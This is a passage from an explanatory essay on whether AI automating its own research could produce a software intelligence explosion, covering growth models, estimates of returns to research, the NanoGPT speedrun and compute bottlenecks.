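When C is fixed, this is the same growth law, with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The loop speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

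The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. This follows from Jones's result that, in steady growth, technology grows λ/β times as fast as labour, because the cumulative total of past labour eventually grows at the same rate as labour. So the threshold p = 1 is also the threshold r = 1. In Forethought's toy model, r is about 0.63 in the version that slows down and about 1.7 in the version that speeds up.

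The values of r and p are equal only at the threshold, where both are 1. Since p − 1 = β(r − 1), an r of 1.2 means a p of 1.1 if β is 0.5, but only 1.05 if β is 0.25. The measure r is useful because researchers can estimate it from the record of human research, before AI has taken over the work. Jones's model also assumes that λ is at most 1, so the loop can speed up only if β is below 1.

The derivation makes the large assumptions that all the researchers are AI systems and that they get cheaper to run but no cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence. That is fair, but the model also errs towards overestimating progress, because labour is its only input and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

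The assumption that C is constant also matters. If r is below 1 but the supply of chips grows exponentially, software progress settles at a steady rate instead of fading, with r/(1 − r) doublings of efficiency for every doubling of computing power. With r = 0.8, that is four doublings, so a loop that can't sustain itself can still greatly amplify growth that comes from elsewhere.

### A worked example near the threshold

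The table shows three values of λ, with β set at 0.5. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Times are in multiples of the first doubling time, so if the first doubling takes six months, ten units are five years.

| λ | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.8 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
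| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The same | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 3.2 | 13.9 | 41.8 |

The figures for ten doublings are sums of geometric series in which the first doubling has length 1. When λ is 0.6, each doubling is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the one before, and the ten lengths add up to (1 − 0.933^10)/(1 − 0.933), which is 0.5/0.067, or about 7.5. When λ is 0.4, the ratio is 2^0.1, or about 1.072, and the sum is (2 − 1)/0.072, or about 13.9.

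The fastest loop (λ = 0.6) completes three doublings, an eightfold gain in software efficiency, only 0.4 units of time before the slowest, or about ten weeks if the first doubling took six months. But by the time the slowest loop completes its tenth doubling, the fastest has just completed its thirty-ninth. The fastest loop reaches a singularity at 14.9 units.

Nobody can currently measure software progress well enough to detect a 7% change from one doubling to the next. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Even perfect measurements over a few doublings wouldn't show whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback, as Ord stresses, and λ and β could change later.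 A measured p above 1 is therefore evidence for a singularity but can't confirm it.

A loop below the threshold can be fast even as it slows down. Forethought considers an r of 0.7 with no duplication, starting when AI takes over all AI research and software capacity is doubling every month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a 32-fold improvement in about ten months. With an r of 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

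### Felten's chess argument

These results concern software efficiency, which has a natural unit (the amount of research work a chip can do), but Good's argument was about intelligence, which has no such unit. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to show why the lack of a unit might matter, in a series on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

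Felten plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in almost a straight line. Perhaps designing machines is like playing chess, Felten suggested, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its performance as a designer. In that case the growth of intelligence is proportional to its own logarithm:

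dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as t log t, barely faster than a straight line. For example, raising intelligence from a thousand units to a million only doubles the number of units gained per year. Felten concluded that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, contrary to Good's claim that it "unquestionably" would. He found diminishing returns of this kind very plausible for machine design, but said that nobody could know for sure. Even in this loop, intelligence never levels off, although its percentage growth rate falls.

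Readers objected that Elo is itself logarithmic. Ord explains that it is the logarithm of a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. By Felten's own figure, programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year, which means their strength grew by a third every year, or more than 5,000-fold over 30 years.

In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted that the two scales were mathematically equivalent, but argued that Elo was the more natural measure of skill. Chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation's classes of player are set at 200-point intervals.

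This is a good reason to use Elo to sort chess players, but it has little bearing on machine design. Felten's equation assumes that a designer's yearly progress is proportional to something like its rating. If progress were instead proportional to something like its strength, dI/dt would be a power of I, and the loop could fall on either side of the threshold. Which assumption is right depends on how much better the resulting machines are, not on the convention used for ratings.

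Felten's second argument in that post is stronger because it works on either scale. Chess skill is limited by perfect play. Suppose a player makes a mistake in 1% of positions and a game lasts 50 moves. That player gets through about half of all games without a mistake, so must score at least 25% against a perfect opponent. Perfect play is therefore at most 200 Elo points above that player. A finite limit on the rating is also a finite limit on the odds, so chess programs have to level off on both scales. We can't infer from chess whether AI research has anything like perfect play close above the human level.

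### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Ord generalises the point by considering capability that grows as an exponential of an exponential. Its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. All three measures describe the same machines, so whether progress is accelerating depends on which one is used. The exponent p also depends on the measure, since exponential growth has a p of 1, while its logarithm grows linearly and has a p of 0. Jafari and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they state that p stays the same under any rescaling of the underlying test losses that preserves their order.

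Whether growth reaches a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity passes every finite number before a certain date, so does its logarithm. The same is true of any two measures that can only grow without limit together. The distinction between slowing down and levelling off also holds under such a change of measure, because a measure has a ceiling exactly when its logarithm does. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether AI's capability has a limit than whether its growth is faster than exponential, unless the unit of capability is specified.

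This protection fails when one measure can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose an AI system's error rate on some kind of task falls from 10% to 5%, then to 1%, then to zero. Its success rate rises to 100% and stops there, but the average number of tasks it completes between failures goes from 10 to 20 to 100 to infinity. The same system therefore appears to level off when measured by success rate and to reach a singularity when measured by tasks between failures.

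METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like the time between failures. It could become infinite just because a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the model still lacked other abilities, such as creativity or learning on the job. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability* (2026), gives another reason not to treat the time horizon as capability itself. If it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5, because the horizon more than doubled.

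Ordinary benchmark scores have a similar problem. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) warns that people look for speed-ups and turning points in graphs of these scores, but that these patterns are meaningful only if the scores have natural units, which most don't.

Software efficiency avoids this difficulty, but gains in efficiency may not bring matching gains in capability. Ord notes that even unlimited effective computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work whose results can't be scored cleanly. Newman's series can illustrate the gap. If a model's IQ were 200 − 20/A, where A is software efficiency and starts at 1, each doubling of efficiency would produce the next model in the series, with IQs of 180, 190, 195 and 197.5. Even if the doublings came faster and faster, in a full runaway with r well above 1, IQ would never pass 200.

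## Why each improvement costs more than the last

The values of β (idea difficulty) and λ (duplication) depend on what makes research harder in practice.

### Where the difficulty comes from

As Newman and Thorstad both argued, researchers use up the easy ideas first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from language models. Deleting repeated text from web data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on were both easy gains that researchers can make only once.

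A finely tuned system is also hard to change without breaking something. Improving a model's coding may damage its writing, so developers have to check each change against everything the model already did well. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks more than 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1–3% of performance (*Lossy self-improvement*, Interconnects, 2026). An AI doing this work would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the model being changed.

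Duplication is different because it depends on who does the research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts λ at about 0.39 for the chess program Stockfish, which means that doubling the amount of testing sped up progress by only about 31%. Copies of one AI model might duplicate even more work, since they tend to produce the same ideas, or less, if they share every result immediately.

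Finally, some algorithms help only at larger scale. METR (2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought argues that because computing power has grown throughout the history of AI, researchers may have been collecting the easy discoveries at each new scale. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns could diminish faster than in the past, making a runaway less likely.

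### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that rising difficulty would prevent human-level AI from arriving by 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more because closer study reveals more variation. A summary of Allen's argument, quoted by Lambert, also claims that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since.

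The best reply is that engineers can build things they don't understand. Cannon (2011) made this point in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, suggesting that scans might let people simulate a brain without knowing how it works. AI developers have since taken another of the routes listed in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, which is to create something equivalent to a brain from scratch. They trained large networks whose inner workings they still understand poorly, and the complexity of neuroscience hardly slowed them down. Fewer patents per person could mean that each invention takes more effort, which is what a β above zero means, so the patent figures don't show that invention is coming to a halt.

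Lambert applies the idea of a brake to the engineering of language models, where it is harder to dismiss. He agrees that AI already helps to build AI, but expects friction to stop the loop from amplifying itself, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement". Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful, and the best human researchers make many ideas work together.

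Each added agent also helps less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, but few people can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, too. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential, though he says AI might still become able to replace most remote workers.

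Much of this friction comes from people, who have to think up the tasks and judge the results. AI that outperformed the best researchers would do those jobs better too. Lambert answers that the models will soon run into the same problem, but he doesn't show that they must. A loop can also lose a lot in every round and still speed up. In the worked example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52% faster, yet the loop runs away. Predicting whether a loop will run away therefore requires measuring how large the losses are, not just showing that they exist.

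One of Lambert's readers replied that new models would create almost unlimited useful training data from mathematics, which would cancel out the growing complexity. That could well happen in subjects where a computer can check the answers, but it has less bearing on Lambert's main worry, which is research that has to balance many goals at once.

### Why Moore's law kept going

The best-known measurements of rising difficulty come from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with progress in many industries. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and the same growth rate now takes 200, research productivity has halved, even though a 2% increase now adds more grain because yields are larger. In the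 2017 working-paper version, they admit that it would be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Their main example is Moore's law, and their work is the source of the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. Chip density doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, growing around 35% a year, while research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and by about 10% a year for the average company in their sample.

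Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry added researchers about as fast as each one's productivity fell. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled a little over four times, while chip density doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of one, beyond which a self-sustaining loop would speed up.

If the chips had done this research themselves, and each doubling of density had doubled the research they could do, research effort would have grown more than a millionfold. An 18-fold increase was enough to keep up the pace, so progress would have accelerated enormously, at least until something else held it back, even though ideas were getting harder to find. AI software could create this kind of feedback.

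The US economy as a whole gives the opposite result. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 0.32, so each doubling of effort produced only about a third of a doubling in productivity. A self-improvement loop with returns like these would slow down. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so we can't predict from that alone which way AI research would go.

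The figure for the whole economy is also uncertain. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data, they could not rule out that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so steadily that 66 yearly observations were only as useful as about three for distinguishing λ from β. Research presumably does affect productivity, but the number of researchers may be the wrong measure of it. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to study the falling price of light. They didn't know how to count the research effort, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs came from so many kinds of research.

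### Estimates of r for software

AI researchers face this counting problem too. They estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Erdil and colleagues have made such estimates, as have Eth and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on the software loop. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) give others.

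| Estimate | What counts as output | What counts as input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Stockfish's gains in strength, converted into equivalent speedups | Tests of proposed changes per day | 0.83 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Training efficiency | Authors of papers | 1.44 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.26 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.89 |
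| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency, plus an allowance for new capabilities | Researchers | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Efficiency of AI software | Researchers | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all are close enough to 1 that different data or a different method could move them to the other side.

The estimate of r for chess depends heavily on the method. Because the chess program Stockfish is open source, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. They treated a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the program's computing time improves its rating by about that much. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Their full statistical model gives 0.83, with a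 standard error of 0.15.

The simple division is wrong because it assumes that all progress comes from the growth in testing. If the developers had run the same number of tests every day, Stockfish would still have improved, and the division would have given an infinite r. The method works only when both series have been growing steadily for a long time, which was roughly true of Moore's law but is much less certain for AI. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the others because the data are much better, and calls it weak evidence against a runaway. But chess programs are a narrow kind of software, and even this estimate doesn't exclude an r above 1.

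The choice of input matters just as much. For language models, Ho and Whitfill first counted published papers on natural language processing, which gave an r of 1.89, well above the threshold. They then tried a measure that combines OpenAI's staff with its computing power. By their figures, each year since late 2022 OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency has improved threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as they suggest, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold, with the same measure of output.

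Neither measure of research input is right. Counting papers on language leaves out discoveries from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision that became part of the Transformer. Counting OpenAI's resources leaves out what the company learned from academics. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise the estimate of r. But many academic ideas may never work at the scale of the largest models, in which case they shouldn't count.

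Output is also hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve: 8, 6 and 7½ months. These are close, but if OpenAI's inputs stay the same, a halving time of eight months gives an r of about 0.9 and one of six months gives about 1.2. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and uses a different model to arrive at returns of 1.07.

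Training efficiency may not be the right output to measure. The number of AI researchers depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run, but most of the data cover how much compute it takes to train one. Eth and Davidson therefore adjust the historical figures. They start from results such as Epoch's for computer vision and a very rough 4 for algorithms in general, which is 28% annual progress divided by about 7% annual growth in programmers and computer-science graduates. They then raise these estimates by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning and faster ways to run models. New capabilities might add another factor of two. This gives them an r of 1 to 4.

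They then cut the range to 0.5–2 if hardware stays constant, because growing computing power may have helped researchers find the better algorithms. Each adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a matter of judgement, and a factor of two could move most of the estimates across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's range, which extends a factor of three in either direction from 1.2, better reflects the uncertainty. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits. Ho and Whitfill warn that under one common assumption about how labour and compute combine, holding compute fixed would cut all their estimates by about two-thirds, to below 1.

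### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows more closely how improvements build on one another. Contestants try to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see which change produced which gain. METR reviewed all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

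METR's analyst used Claude Code to help sort the records by the depth and source of the idea. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapting existing ideas contributed a further factor of three, and new inventions a factor of only 1.6. By depth, shallow and moderately difficult changes together made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ones contributed a further factor of about 1.5. One record cut training time by 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released library.

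This fits the view that people use up the easy ideas first. Only one of the first 20 records required inventing something new, but about a third of the later ones did, as contributors caught up with published research and had to find new ideas. But the easy ideas didn't always come first. The third record introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted. Contributors were still finding simple improvements late in the contest.

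Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a person. All four were shallow or moderate improvements that imported or adapted existing ideas, though one of the agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR points out that four recent human records chosen at random would look much the same, so these four don't show that agents can find only easy improvements.

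The contest can't provide an estimate of r because nobody recorded the effort, including failed attempts. The teams behind the four agents also didn't publish how much computing they used or how closely people guided the agents. METR (2026) adds in a July post that reports of such contributions favour successes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to compare the costs of agents and people directly. The agents' early results on the speedrun were underwhelming, though newer models may do better.

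The company Prime Intellect has since tested newer models on a related contest, and its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. Contestants may change only the optimizer (the part of the code that adjusts the model's weights) and its settings (Bakouch 2026, *the era of (auto) research*). The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap that the leaderboard measures, compared with 53.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 39.4% for Opus 4.8. Better models get further, but the leaderboard's figures imply that Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in the first 24 hours and needed more than a week to close as much again.

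The speedrun also bears on whether software progress depends on growing hardware, since the model stays small and the chips stay the same. METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, of progress since the original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Both found that the computation needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, compared with about three for language models in general. We should expect such a gap if many of the best algorithms help only at larger scale. The gap doesn't prove that they do, because far fewer people have worked on small models and the two figures measure somewhat different things.

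### Applying the estimates to superhuman AI

All of these estimates of r describe human researchers. They should partly carry over to mildly superhuman AI, because a problem is equally hard whoever works on it. Duplication may not carry over, since it depends on how similar the researchers are and how well they share their results. The data can't separate the two effects. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% intervals run from 0.22 to 4.05 for β and from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ. Their ratio is known more precisely than either number, so knowing exactly how much AI systems duplicate one another's research wouldn't be enough to correct r for it.

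The estimates are also of little use for judging the value of greater intelligence. In the standard model, research effort is a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is less of a problem for mildly superhuman AI, because every copy would be at least as good as the best human researchers, so more copies would mean more useful work.

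The model still leaves out what happens when the copies get smarter. Ho and Whitfill suggest that intelligence might be so valuable in research that the true r is much higher than the estimates. But they also say that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower if intelligence is the output that matters.

Economists designed Jones's equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. After automation, it could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. The equation may therefore exaggerate how fast progress would be just after automation, even if the estimate of r is correct.

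We can't tell from any of these numbers whether AI would level off, because a constant r above zero never produces a ceiling. If software had a ceiling, r would fall towards zero as software improved. Most of the estimates outside chess use a single average rate of progress over several years, so we can't tell from them whether r has been falling.

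## Research compute and human work as bottlenecks

The equation behind these estimates leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and adding AI researchers doesn't provide any. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a week and has 100 researchers, who each design one a week. If it adds 9,900 AI researchers, it will get 10,000 designs a week but can still test only 100. The researchers can pick the best designs and improve them before testing, so progress should speed up, though probably by much less than a hundredfold.

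People can be a bottleneck in the same way, for as long as AI can't do all of the work.

### How easily labour can replace compute

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The usual formula for combining research compute K and labour L into total research effort F is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

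where γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens if labour grows and compute doesn't. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

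When σ is 0.5, the formula is 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). Raising L to 100 while K stays at 1 gives 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98. More labour can't raise the result past 2, because the compute term stays at 0.5. When σ is 2, the formula is (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². The same inputs give 5.5², or about 30, and the result keeps growing as labour grows.

The limit in the last column applies to research effort, and so to the speed of progress rather than to capability. Once effort is close to its maximum, AI research behaves like Jones's economy with a constant number of researchers, in which technology improves without limit but at a falling percentage rate. A shortage of research compute is therefore normally a reason to expect capability to grow more slowly, rather than level off.

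Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a loop with fixed chips would run away once AI can replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, just as it does when labour is the only input.
- If σ is 1, r has to be above 1/(1−γ). With the weight of two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill give compute, r would have to be above 3.
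- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as technology advances, which means a β below zero. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off a runaway without any help from AI.

These are long-run conditions, and a loop with σ below 1 can still speed up for a while. In the example with equal weights, 1% more labour at first produces 0.5% more research effort, so the loop accelerates if r is above 2. Once labour has grown a hundredfold, acceleration requires r to be above 3.5 if σ is 0.83, and above 101 if σ is 0.5. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill suggested that σ itself could start above 1 and then fall, in which case progress would accelerate at first and fizzle out later.

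### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of research compute and staff that gets its research done. Under this assumption, a company should use σ% more compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff.

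Two versions of this calculation give opposite answers. One counts all research compute equally and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a hundred times as much labour would produce about 35 times the research effort. The other assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

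The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if it could easily replace people. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

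The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. If 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year, as the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, research compute was instead nine times the compute of the final training runs. The error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong.

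The higher estimate is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if it were correct to count all compute equally, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. That is a good reason to doubt the higher estimate, but it doesn't show that the lower one is right. Ho and Whitfill have proposed testing this more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each of them makes.

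### Smaller and better experiments

Tom Davidson responds to the objection that compute would limit progress in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital elsewhere in the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute have equal weights in AI research, these estimates imply that unlimited AI labour could speed it up by a maximum of between two and 100 times. Davidson thinks any limit below ten times is implausible.

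Davidson gives several reasons for not applying those estimates to AI. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Another reason is that AI researchers can run smaller experiments, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent option.

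His most important argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments, and better software lets each experiment use less of it. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs have doubled, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. In symbols, F(AK, AL) = A × F(K, L), and the threshold goes back to r = 1. When a commenter made a similar point about Whitfill's own paper, Whitfill accepted it. He added that the two kinds of efficiency might improve at different rates, and that with σ below 1 the slower one would determine how fast research effort grows.

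A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative enough. More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of these, because it also uses the algorithms to train a more capable model, and the experiments have to keep up with that model. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He also notes that the world has been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

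This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence that labour can easily replace large experiments. The number of AI researchers was also growing quickly, and each may have achieved less for lack of compute.

The usefulness of small experiments also depends on whether the algorithms that work on small models are the ones that matter for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains grew with scale, so small experiments may understate them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it further does nothing until the company gets more chips. Unlike an ordinary shortage of research compute, this limit would make capability level off.

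The historical pattern may not continue. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that would keep improving models of a fixed size. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for them.

Davidson's other main reply is that AI will choose and design experiments better, and there is now some direct evidence on this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight unpublished research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code every time, so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions,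 at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

By this measure, having Opus 5.5 choose the experiments is worth as much as running them 2.3 times as fast. With σ below 1, that multiplies the maximum speed of research by 2.3 but doesn't remove the maximum. To keep raising it, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments, as the recent trend suggests it might. But models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The problems were also small, quick to give feedback and easy to score, and Jaffe and Sherburn had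 chosen them in advance, whereas researchers at a company also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore do little to slow the early stages of a runaway. But the formula implies that even those stages could be considerably slower than in a model without the bottleneck. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises about 32-fold if σ is 1 but only about tenfold if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times the labour, the increases are 316-fold and 20-fold.

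According to Forethought, Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. In this measure, an algorithm that halves the compute needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

### Tasks that only people can do

So far, the argument has assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli considers what happens before then, using a model in which research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. The number of people stays fixed, and so do the chips that run AI researchers. AI can improve in two ways:

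- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- Efficiency is the amount of research work that AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people eventually limit research output. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise output above 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the people could produce alone, where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, the limit is ten times, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times, which leaves much more room for acceleration.

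If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. Total research output can't exceed the combined labour of the people and the AI researchers that the chips can already run. Progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and the workforce isn't growing.

Tadepalli turns this into two conditions. As the level of AI technology A rises, efficiency grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). With λ for duplication and β for idea difficulty, as before, a runaway requires both

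r_E = λη/β > 1

and

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the value of r for this kind of efficiency. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the long run, progress speeds up only if the smaller of the two is above 1, however large the other is.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns, r_E, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r_E of 1.07.

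The estimated returns depend on how efficiency is measured. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), nobody knows how similar the returns are for training models and for running them. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a direct measure of running costs, the falling cost of using open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. One of these counts only gains that don't depend on scale. At 9% a year, it is so low that using it alone would imply efficiency returns of about 0.1.

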